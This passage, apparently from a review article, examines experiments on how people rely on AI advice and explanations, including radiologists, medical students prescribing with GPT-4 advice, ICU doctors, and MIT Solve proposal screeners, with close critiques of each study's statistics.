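In the second experiment, people completed two sessions and were told between them that the model had been updated. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were right, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone. The groups' average agreement in the second session was 63%, 62% and 61%, with no significant difference. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear about an update. This is plausible, but every group heard about the update, so the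 experiment can't show whether the announcement had this effect.

Order may have mattered less here because people could often see the face and did not need to rely on their opinion of the model. The early errors were also less extreme, since the face model was right 40% of the time even at its worst, whereas the insect system could begin with 21 errors in a row. Together, the insect and face experiments suggest that first impressions matter most to people who know enough to notice early errors but not enough to be sure of every later case.

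### Radiologists who first saw ten right suggestions

The largest drop in accuracy comes from an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and put each into one of the standard categories for how suspicious it looks. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

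| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, although they did far better than the others. The table doesn't give acceptance rates directly. A radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category on the scale. The figures also don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without any suggestion.

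The radiologists may have drawn a sensible conclusion from a misleading sample. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them good reason to expect it to be reliable. A common way to estimate a success rate from a short run is to add one to the successes and two to the attempts, which here gives 11/12, or about 92%. But only 70% of the remaining suggestions were correct. If the first ten had come from the same mix, the chance of all ten being correct would have been 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

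The study can't show how much those ten cases contributed, because every radiologist saw them and no comparison group started with a mixture of right and wrong suggestions. Radiologists might have followed the wrong suggestions anyway because the mammograms were hard to judge. Sánchez describes another experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Doctors can evidently follow bad advice without first learning to trust a particular machine.

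### Whether long experiments make people careless

In many experiments, people judge dozens of cases in one sitting, as they did with 50 beer reviews in a study by Bansal and colleagues. If participants get tired and stop checking the model's decisions, the experiment may cause some of the over-reliance it measures.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested this with 47 people. Participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, with a model's prediction shown above the text. Some also saw words highlighted by LIME. The biographies came in blocks of five, each with one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track over-reliance from block to block. Some people did all ten blocks in one session, while others did one block per session, with sessions at least an hour apart.

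Over-reliance rose significantly as the series went on, and people spent less time on each biography. For people who did everything in one session without explanations, the fitted time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Acceptance of correct predictions also rose, so carelessness may not fully explain the change. The paper doesn't report that acceptance rate, but it can be calculated from the lines fitted to overall agreement and over-reliance, because four fifths of the predictions were correct. The table shows the result for the one-session group without explanations.

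| | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with all predictions | 72% | 82% |
| Agreed with right predictions | 78% | 87% |
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 47% | 60% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

People became more willing to agree with the model, but no worse at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones. This fits better with their having learned that the model was usually right than with their having stopped looking. They may have read faster because they had become used to the task. Their overall accuracy probably rose, since they gained about nine points on the many right predictions and lost about 13 on the few wrong ones. These estimates are rough because each of the four groups had only about a dozen people. Noise could easily hide a moderate fall in their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

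Splitting the task into short sessions didn't clearly reduce over-reliance. Based on the fitted lines, people accepted an average of about 54% of wrong predictions when they did the whole task in one session, with or without explanations. In short sessions, they accepted about 54% without explanations and 65% with them. None of these differences was significant when the researchers compared each person's total. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the short sessions may have been as tiresome as one long one.

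The whole task took about 23 minutes on average, whereas someone who approves an AI agent's actions at work may do so for months. Sánchez reports one longer study, by Budzyń and colleagues, which followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after they started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of cases in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after.

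The doctors may have come to depend on the AI to point out growths. But the study had no comparison group, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. It also measured what doctors found without the AI, so it did not directly test how well they check the AI's decisions.

### How trust changes from case to case

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured people's trust in a simulated assistant after every case and compared it with what they did next. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. In each of 30 cases, participants gave their own answer, saw the assistant's answer and confidence score, and then gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

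The more trust people had just reported in the assistant, the more likely they were to switch to its answer when they disagreed with it. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The correlation between trust and switching was very strong, from 0.80 to 0.95. But the researchers calculated it from the average switching rate at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so trust would predict a single decision much less well. The correlation also combines differences between people with changes within one person, so it can't show how much someone's behaviour changes when their trust rises or falls.

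The researchers also tried to estimate trust from the assistant's record. One of their formulas updates trust after each case:

new trust = r × outcome + (1 − r) × old trust

The outcome is 1 if the assistant was right and −1 if it was wrong, trust starts at 0, and r sets how much the latest case counts. For example, if r is 0.2 and trust is 0.5, an error lowers trust to 0.2 and a right answer raises it to 0.6. The formula gives recent cases the most weight, whereas a lasting first impression would give more weight to the earliest ones.

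In new sessions, its estimates correlated at 0.43 with the trust people reported. The best of the five methods reached 0.51, and all five were poor at detecting very low or very high trust. People's trust evidently depends on more than a running count of right and wrong answers.

### Explanations that adapt to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason then tested whether an assistant could correct for too much or too little trust. When a person's trust was below 5, the assistant added a few sentences supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. GPT-4o had written both kinds of explanation. Some of the other participants always saw explanations, and the rest never did.

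When people had little trust in the model, supporting explanations led them to reject 13 to 31% fewer right answers, depending on the task. When their trust was high, reasons for doubt led them to accept 10 to 23% fewer wrong answers. People's final answers also became more accurate in both cases. Always showing the same kind of explanation worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. The researchers suspect that people who kept seeing explanations for wrong answers stopped trusting the explanations. If so, familiarity with a model's explanations can make people less willing to use the good ones.

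A final experiment replaced the simulated assistant with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, and gave science questions to 30 people in each group. The table covers moments when trust was low or high.

| | No explanations | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right answers when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong answers when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
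| Sum of the two error rates at low or high trust | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Final accuracy at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

People who saw adapted explanations were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at these moments, not just more or less willing to accept answers. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which equals 100 minus the sum of the two error rates, rose from 16.5 to 31.8 points.

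The explanations could affect who reached a moment of low or high trust, and when, which weakens the comparison. For instance, someone whose trust rose because of a good explanation would leave the low-trust group. The people in each row may therefore differ between the two conditions, even though the researchers assigned them at random at the start.

The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second delay before people could answer, which may have made them think harder. In a separate test with science questions, a 10-second pause when trust was high reduced over-reliance without any explanation. But when trust was low, a message that the AI was "thinking" for 10 seconds before it answered had little effect. A delay may help only if people already have an answer to think about.

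Outside the laboratory, an assistant would have to ask people repeatedly how much they trust the model, since the researchers couldn't estimate this well from the record. It would also need to determine whether that trust was justified, because high trust is sensible when a model is nearly always right, and giving people reasons to doubt its answers could then do more harm than good.

### Feedback and deliberate training

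People who get no feedback learn only from the errors they recognise. If a model is wrong in 20% of cases and a reviewer notices half of its errors, she may conclude that it is wrong in only 10%. She most needs to learn about the errors she misses, but they don't affect her opinion of the model. The novices in the insect experiment overestimated the system for much the same reason.

Feedback after each case reveals every error, but a good model makes few. If the model is right 95% of the time, people will see about ten errors in 200 cases. That is enough to estimate the error rate roughly, but if the errors are of five different kinds, they will see only about two of each. Training could save time by showing a model's errors together and explaining what they have in common.

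Few of the experiments with feedback could show whether people learn where a model fails. In the studies by Srinivasan and Thomason, the simulated assistant was right or wrong at random, with odds that depended only on its confidence score. No kind of question was especially hard for it, so people couldn't have discovered one. The model in the review experiment by Bansal and colleagues made real errors that people could learn from, but every participant got feedback, so the results can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

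Deliberate training doesn't necessarily work either. In a study of 234 people judging whether reviews described real experiences, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested an exercise in debugging an AI system. The exercise did not help people estimate how well the AI performed or rely on it more appropriately.

General lessons about AI may not protect people from a particular model's mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. All of them could consult a language model, but for a randomly chosen half, its suggestions contained serious planted errors in three of six cases. The doctors who received the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately than the others, so the course didn't fully protect them from bad advice. The course may still have helped, but the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison, so we can't tell.

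## Trials with doctors and medical students

The 44 doctors who had taken the AI course knew their subject, unlike the online workers and students in most experiments on explanations. A trial with doctors can show whether medical training helps people notice a wrong recommendation or a doubtful reason for it. Such a trial can also use realistic cases, such as a chest X-ray with notes about the patient, that may be hard to judge even after years of practice.

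Medical trials also have weaknesses. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of a model's decisions about medical images. The median study had 10 clinicians, and only four studies took place during real or nearly real care. None tested whether clinicians get better over time at judging when to rely on a model, and few reported what happened to patients afterwards.

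The models' error rates also tend to be high. In the three trials below with known answers, the model was wrong in 27%, 30% and 50% of cases. Doctors would presumably see fewer errors from a model a hospital had chosen to buy, and might check it less carefully.

### Medical students and explained prescriptions

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China. Each student answered 15 exam questions that described a patient and asked which of five medicines to prescribe. The advice came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that answered 73.4% of the 817 questions in the question bank correctly. The researchers drew questions from the bank at random, so the model's errors occurred at their natural rate for this task. The students answered 61.7% of a first set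 of questions correctly without advice.

For every question, students first divided 100 percentage points among the five medicines according to how likely each was to be right. They then predicted how much more certain the advice would make them. Finally, they saw the advice and could change their percentages. Half of the students saw a written explanation with the advice. Within each half, some saw a single recommendation and others saw the model's top two choices with percentages, such as 70% and 30%.

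The payment for each set of percentages, in yuan, was

payment = 2 − Σ(p − x)²

where p is the probability a student gave to a medicine, and x is 1 for the right medicine and 0 for the others. Someone who put everything on the right medicine earned 2 yuan, someone who put everything on a wrong one earned nothing, and someone who gave each medicine 20% earned 1.2. Under this rule, people expect to earn most by reporting what they really believe. The average student earned 108 yuan (about $15) for an hour's session, roughly five times the local hourly minimum wage. Better answers also increased a donation to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

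The table shows accuracy, by which Khanna and colleagues mean the average probability students gave to the right medicine after seeing the advice.

| Student's first choice | Model's advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| All students | Right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
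| All students | Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Overall, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the model was right (95% interval 4.9 to 7.7) and lowered it by 4.9 points when the model was wrong (1.8 to 8.0). Nearly all of the effect came from cases where only the student or only the model was right. In these cases, explanations moved students towards the model by about 14 points, whichever of the two was right. Judging from the averages in the table, the model was right about three times as often as the student in these cases, so explanations raised students' accuracy on balance.

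The model's wrong advice badly misled students even without an explanation. Students whose first choice was right gave that choice a probability of only 35.7% after the model recommended something else.

### Where the gains and losses cancel

If a is the share of cases in which the model is right, the average effect of the explanations in percentage points is

6.3 × a − 4.9 × (1 − a)

The net effect of the explanations is zero when the model's accuracy, a, is 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%. At the model's actual accuracy of 73%, the explanations added 3.3 points. With a model that was right 90% of the time, the same effects would add 5.2 points.

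The 44% is a rough figure. The most and least favourable ends of both intervals give values from 19% to 62%, all below the accuracy of the model in the experiment. The calculation also assumes that people would respond to explanations in the same way if the model were much better or worse. Students who knew that a model was wrong more than half the time would probably ignore more of its advice, with or without explanations.

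Results also varied with the format of the model's advice. With a single recommendation, explanations added 6.6 points when the model was right and subtracted 3.1 when it was wrong, though the loss was not statistically significant. With two choices and their percentages, the gain was 6.0 points and the loss was 6.6, both significant. Gains and losses would cancel out at a model accuracy of 32% in the first format and 52% in the second.

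Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages make misleading explanations more harmful. However, the two losses differ by only 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.2 points based on the paper's figures, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Students who saw percentages were also more accurate without an explanation, so their accuracy could fall further. When the model was wrong, they gave the right medicine 11.6% of the time even with an explanation, compared with 10.4% for students who saw a single recommendation without one.

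### More influence, but not clearly worse judgement

The paper explains these results with a simple model of how people update their beliefs. Suppose the advice comes from a model with accuracy m, and each of the other four medicines is equally likely to be its mistake. The odds that its recommendation is right should then change as follows:

new odds = old odds × m / ((1 − m) / 4)

A student who gave the recommended medicine a 30% chance of being right should raise this to about 82% if m is 0.73. The researchers suppose a persuasive explanation multiplies the new odds by an extra factor. If it doubles them, the student ends up at 90%, whether or not the recommendation is right. The researchers assume explanations are equally persuasive for right and wrong advice. This fits the nearly identical ratings that Kim and colleagues collected for ChatGPT's explanations of right and wrong answers.

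The formula also works in reverse, to find how accurate the model would have to be to justify a student's change of mind. (The paper's own illustration contains a slip. Moving from 30% to 85% implies an accuracy of about 77%, not 85%.)

| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of the model | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy implied by students without explanations | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy implied by students with explanations | 88.2% | 79.2% |

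Students relied too much on the advice even without explanations. Explanations increased their reliance by about four points when the advice was right and three when it was wrong. This is less than a third of the 15-point excess over the model's true accuracy that the paper emphasises. With or without explanations, students relied on right advice eight or nine points more than on wrong advice. By this measure, explanations made students follow the model more but didn't make them worse at telling right advice from wrong.

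Khanna and colleagues nevertheless argue that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong, because explanations made them revise their percentages more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. This comparison is hard to interpret because, when the model was right, many students had already given its choice a high probability and had less room to raise it. That alone could make revisions larger after wrong advice.

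Explanations made students more certain even when the model was wrong. The researchers measured certainty by adding the squares of the five probabilities, which gives 0.2 for someone with no idea and 1 for someone who is sure. Explanations raised it from 0.89 to 0.92 when the model was right and from 0.84 to 0.89 when it was wrong. A student who is certain of the wrong medicine is less likely to look it up or ask a colleague, though this experiment allowed neither.

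### Who should see the explanations

The researchers also grouped the students by how accurate and how certain they were before seeing advice. Students with above-average accuracy but below-average certainty did worst. Explanations raised their accuracy by 3.6 points when the model was right and lowered it by 12.4 when it was wrong, so these students would benefit only if the model were right more than about 78% of the time. Students with low accuracy and high certainty gained 14.9 points when the model was right and lost 3.7 when it was wrong.

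It makes sense that better students would gain less from being pushed towards the model. But the analysis was exploratory, and a regression showed no significant difference between more and less accurate students in how much explanations harmed them when the model was wrong. The paper calls the groups "experts" and "novices", although both were made up of students.

Khanna and colleagues use these results to argue against rules that require explanations for everyone, such as those they see in the EU's AI Act. They calculate that showing explanations only to the less accurate half of doctors would raise accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for showing them to all doctors. But the 4.7 points seem to be the average gain among only the doctors who would see explanations. If the other half gained nothing, the average gain over all doctors would be about 2.4 points, less than the 3.3 from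 showing explanations to everyone.

The paper also gets the dollar value wrong. It values the 3.3 points at $1.82 billion a year, based on 500 million diagnoses and $11,000 per error, but those inputs give about $180 billion, a hundred times as much. Neither figure means much, because the effect comes from students answering exam questions.

### Chest X-rays with text and heat maps

The Wuhan experiment used ordinary explanations from a language model and did not vary their quality. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked specialists to rate the quality of every explanation, so they could compare good and bad explanations of both right and wrong advice.

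The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each person judged 80 X-rays, each shown with a short patient history. For every X-ray, a model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely, maybe or not present. The model was right in 70% of cases. Participants who scored in the top fifth received double pay.

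Participants judged 20 X-rays with the model's suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both, in random order. Grad-CAM produced the heat maps, and the model had learned to write its explanations from sentences in hospital radiology reports. Participants believed they were using four different models, but the same network made all the suggestions.

Three experienced radiologists rated from 1 to 7 how much correct medical information each explanation contained. An explanation can score well even when the advice is wrong, for example if it describes a real shadow on the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease. It can also score badly when the advice is right. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating into two groups, labelled "better" and "worse" in the table below. An explanation matched the advice if it was better and the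 advice was right, or if it was worse and the advice was wrong.

| Comparison | Cases | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Text against heat map | All wrong advice | −6.2 |
| Text against both together | All wrong advice | −7.3 |
| Text against no explanation | Wrong advice, better explanation | −10.1 |
| Text against heat map | Right advice, worse explanation | +6.6 |
| Text against both together | Right advice, worse explanation | +5.7 |
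| Heat map against no explanation | Explanation didn't match the advice | −4.9 |
| Both together against no explanation | Explanation didn't match the advice | −3.9 |

All but the last of these differences were statistically significant, though the p-values don't account for the number of comparisons. Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions.

Written explanations led people to agree with 67.3% of the model's suggestions, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other three versions. This made them less accurate when the model was wrong and more accurate when it was right but its explanation was poor. The paper concludes that text leads to over-reliance, but across all wrong advice, it reports significant differences only between text and the two versions with heat maps. Text was significantly worse than no explanation only when the wrong advice came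 with one of the better explanations.

People's accuracy depended more on the quality of a heat map than on that of a text, so they seem to have used the heat maps to judge the advice. In the age-guessing experiment by Chu and colleagues, by contrast, even random heat maps made no significant difference. Doctors know where in the lungs to look for signs of a disease, whereas few people know exactly which parts of a face reveal someone's age. This supports the idea that people need to know which features should matter before they can learn anything from highlighting. The tasks differed in many other ways, though, and no trial has compared doctors and laypeople on the same heat maps.

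Text and a heat map together gave the best results when the explanation matched the advice, though the paper gives the gain over no explanation as 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 in another. But a hospital can't choose to show only matching explanations, because it would first have to know which advice was wrong. Fok's warning that models can be wrong for believable reasons and right for bad ones therefore still applies.

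Wrong advice usually came with much less accurate explanations, which should help people notice it. But the researchers selected cases so that good and bad explanations would be about equally common, which probably created more mismatches between the quality of the advice and the quality of its explanation than doctors would see in ordinary use. The combination of text and heat map might therefore do better in a hospital than its average in this experiment suggests.

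Participants' opinions were a poor guide to these results. They liked text best and heat maps least, slightly below no explanation. On average, they guessed that the version with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the version with text, although both were equally accurate. Text, alone or combined with heat maps, added about seven seconds to the 36 seconds participants spent on an X-ray without an explanation.

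### Whether doctors follow explained doses more

Intensive-care doctors often have to choose a dose with no agreed right answer. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied such decisions with 86 intensive-care doctors in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Each doctor saw 16 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

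For each patient, the doctors saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a model's suggested doses, or those suggestions with a list of the facts that had influenced them most.

| Shown to the doctor | Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) |
|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 |
| Model's dose | 90 |
| Model's dose with explanation | 85 |

The changes are distances, in either direction, from the doses that doctors chose without advice. The explanation didn't increase the model's influence on fluid doses, and the average change in the vasopressor dose was the same with and without the explanation. Doctors spent about the same amount of time per patient in every condition (79 to 83 seconds), so they can't have spent much extra time studying the explanations.

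Some doctors said the listed facts made little medical sense as reasons for the dose. Others may have formed an early habit of using or ignoring the explanations. On average, doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who found them more useful didn't follow the explained advice any more closely.

The trial had no right answers, so it can't show whether explanations made doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less. To test that, the researchers would need advice that was clearly safe or unsafe.

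### Where doctors look when advice is unsafe

The same group used such advice in a smaller study with eye-tracking glasses. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin as the patient, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors examined the patient, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, and then saw recommended doses on a large screen. The researchers had made up these recommendations, and some were unsafe. Four explanations appeared beside each one: similar patients from the training data, the facts that mattered most, expected deaths, and the values the model assigned to different doses.

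The glasses recorded fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice, so they evidently noticed that something was wrong. They also looked at the explanations more, averaging 94 fixations for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, but the study was too small to tell whether this difference was due to chance.

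The researchers attribute almost all of the extra attention to the recommendation itself. If the 94 and 75 are averages per explanation, as they seem to be, the four explanations together would account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or nearly a third. So the study doesn't rule out that doctors consult explanations more when advice looks dangerous.

There is no sign that looking more changed what doctors prescribed. The researchers measured how far each doctor moved towards the advice:

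influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who first chose 100 ml, saw a recommendation of 300 ml and settled on 150 ml would score 0.25. For both safe and unsafe advice, this score had no clear relationship with how often doctors looked at the advice and explanations.

Doctors' final vasopressor doses were much further from unsafe recommendations than from safe ones (0.30 against 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute), but their final fluid doses were about as far from unsafe recommendations as from safe ones (155 against 171 ml per hour). These distances depend partly on how extreme the recommendations were, so they don't show how much of the unsafe advice doctors accepted. Because every doctor saw all four explanations, the study also can't show whether doctors would have rejected fewer unsafe doses without them.

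Doctors' ratings of the explanations didn't match where they looked. They rated the explanation that showed similar patients at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, far below the 3.2 they gave explanations in general. Yet they looked at the similar patients most, relative to how much of their view each explanation filled. The doctors may have found the similar patients hard to understand, or interesting but no help in choosing a dose.

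### Hospital admissions and 86% agreement

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten doctors agreed on average with 86% of a model's predictions, although half were wrong. The doctors, at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed 10 real patients with COVID-19. For every patient, they saw predictions of whether the patient needed to stay in hospital, with three kinds of explanation: SHAP's list of influential facts, a small decision tree, and a diagram of how the facts affect one another's probabilities.

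The doctors made 100 judgements, 50 of them about wrong predictions, and agreed with the model 86 times. Ud Din and colleagues describe this as 86% agreement even on wrong predictions, but the figure covers right and wrong predictions together. Since at most 50 of the 86 agreements were with right predictions, the doctors must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

That is a high rate, but the explanations may not have caused it. The study had no decision-only condition, and doctors said whether they agreed only after seeing all three explanations. They also saw the five right predictions first, just as the radiologists first saw ten right suggestions about mammograms. A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic. Many of these patients were probably borderline cases, and another doctor might reasonably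 have agreed with the model.

Doctors with more experience tended to agree with the model's predictions more often, and the three who knew something about AI agreed less often (70 to 80% of the time). With only ten doctors, either pattern could easily be due to chance. Two doctors thought aloud as they worked. One spent longer on the patients' details when the prediction was wrong, but both still agreed with 90% of the predictions.

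### How rarely imaging studies test for over-reliance

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, of which 33 explicitly measured trust or confidence, and 24 of those reported that explanations improved it. Only 11 of the 51 considered whether explanations stop clinicians from uncritically accepting wrong decisions, which the reviewers call safety, and six of those tested it explicitly.

| Explanation | Clinicians | Effect on safety, as the reviewers classed it |
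|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | 16 | Positive: accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% |
| Reasons for and against a diagnosis | 10 | Positive: accuracy rose |
| Scores for medical features, with typical cases | 6 | Mixed: more confidence in right and wrong decisions |
| Coloured heat maps | 16 | None: accuracy didn't improve |
| Three explanations of hospital admissions | 10 | Negative: 86% agreement |
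| Increasingly detailed explanations | 28 | Negative: accuracy fell |

The six studies included 86 clinicians in total, and several of the results provide little evidence about over-reliance. For example, accuracy could rise by two points because clinicians accepted more of the model's right decisions, rather than fewer of its wrong ones. The admissions study by Bergomi and colleagues counts as negative, although it couldn't compare explained predictions with unexplained ones.

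The reviewers suggest that similar cases and medical concepts help clinicians more than heat maps do, because clinicians have to compare possibilities instead of just looking at a marked region. The heartbeat study by Suresh and colleagues is consistent with this. But the review's strongest evidence for examples is an experiment with 118 people who weren't medical experts, which compared heat maps with altered images that would have changed the model's decision. The advantages the reviewers report for the altered images are in understanding, trust and satisfaction.

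The evidence that heat maps add little is somewhat better. In one of the stronger studies in the review, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from 25 scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map wasn't statistically significant. Of the changes they made because of the heat map, 31% were for the worse. Heat maps also did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions in a larger mammography experiment with 92 radiologists, which Ud Din and colleagues left out of their main analysis because people had designed its explanations by hand.

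## Studies of people at work

In most medical trials, doctors know that their answers won't affect a patient. Studies closer to ordinary work use an organisation's own cases and often its own staff, but the right answers to those cases are often less certain.

### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for projects that address social problems. Staff reject about half of the applications before outside judges see the rest. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an early draft by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a test of whether GPT-4 could help with this first screening. The researchers drew 48 proposals at random from the 531 submitted to a 2024 health competition and asked 228 people to pass or reject them. Their plan in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials in advance, was for around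 400 participants.

Each person screened proposals under two of three conditions: no recommendation, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject without reasons, and the same recommendation with written reasons. Even people who saw no recommendation could open an AI-written summary of the proposal.

Screeners had to reject a proposal if it failed any of five criteria. They regarded three as factual: whether the project had at least a prototype, addressed the competition's question and depended on technology. The other two were matters of opinion: whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth a judge's time.

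| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the proposal | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Agreed with GPT-4 overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when it recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed when it recommended rejecting | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Agreed with rejections on factual criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Agreed with rejections on criteria of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

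The last two rows come from the draft's regression estimates. People in the "No AI" column never saw GPT-4's recommendations, so the 54% is how often people would have agreed with GPT-4 anyway. Showing the recommendation alone raised agreement by 19 points, and adding reasons raised it by only two more. The reasons mattered mainly when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a subjective criterion, where they raised agreement by about 12 points (p = 0.006).

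Screeners can look in an application for evidence of a prototype, but they have no similar way to check whether a proposal is "good enough", so a confidently written explanation may influence them more on that question.

Screeners also had little time to check. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal. GPT-4 wrote around 200 words of reasons for each of the five criteria, or about 1,000 words to read on top of the application. Yet screeners took no longer when they had reasons, so they must have skipped much of the reasons or read less of the application.

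The draft reports similar effects for the 72 experts, who were MIT Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates, and the 156 non-experts, who were students or recent graduates. The one clear difference came when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal and gave reasons. Non-experts then became about 16 percentage points more likely to pass it than without AI, and experts only about 3 points.

### How the conclusion changed

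The draft measured the quality of the decisions using ratings that MIT Solve judges had given the same 48 proposals. If people screen well, the proposals they pass should have higher ratings than those they reject. The table shows the gap between the two groups' average ratings, calculated from the draft's estimates.

| Judges' rating | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
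| Fit with the competition | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

People separated better proposals from worse ones more successfully with recommendations, whether or not these came with reasons, than they did alone. Seven of the eight improvements were statistically significant. The draft's figures don't support its claim that people did better with recommendations alone than with reasons. The gaps for the two kinds of help differ by less than 0.07, with a standard error of roughly 0.05, and the gap for feasibility is slightly larger with reasons.

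A conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), described the result more cautiously. It reported that screening with AI beat screening without it, whether or not the AI gave explanations, and that explanations increased compliance but not quality. Boussioux also said that AI had improved screening with or without explanations in an undated interview, the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?*

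The 2026 version is more critical of explanations. It concludes that recommendations alone improve decision quality, "whereas narrative explanations do not" (quoted in Wright 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). The researchers report that giving reasons led people to follow more of GPT-4's recommendations to reject, including wrong ones. They argue that people read the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves, and so overrode fewer of GPT-4's mistakes.

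The new conclusion seems to come from a new measure rather than new participants. The 2026 version also describes 228 people, but it classes each decision as right or wrong. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account, says that four human experts supplied the benchmark.

According to that account, people accepted GPT-4's recommendations 67% of the time overall, but in the draft this figure includes people who never saw the recommendations. Okoone and Wright both call all 228 participants experienced evaluators, although more than two thirds were students or recent graduates.

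### Four experts as the right answer

Nobody knows how the rejected projects would have turned out, so nobody can be certain which screening decisions were right. The four experts' judgement is a reasonable guide to which proposals deserved a closer look, but if it is the standard, whether a rejection counts as a mistake depends partly on how strict those experts were.

The researchers also chose how strict GPT-4 would be. They prompted it to pass only proposals that clearly met the criterion, and they treated any score below 75% as a fail, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 passed only 42% of the proposals. With a lower threshold, it would have recommended fewer rejections, and fewer wrong ones, so some of the harm blamed on the reasons it gave may come from the threshold.

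Okoone reports that reasons also reduced the opposite mistake, passing proposals that the experts would have rejected. When one kind of mistake becomes less common and the other more common, people may just have become stricter, without getting worse at telling good proposals from bad ones.

In the draft, adding reasons to a recommendation changed about five in every 100 decisions from a pass to a rejection. If the experts would have passed three of those five proposals, the change introduces three mistakes and corrects two, so accuracy falls by one point. If they would have passed only two, accuracy rises by one point. A small difference in the experts' standards could determine whether the reasons appear to improve or reduce accuracy.

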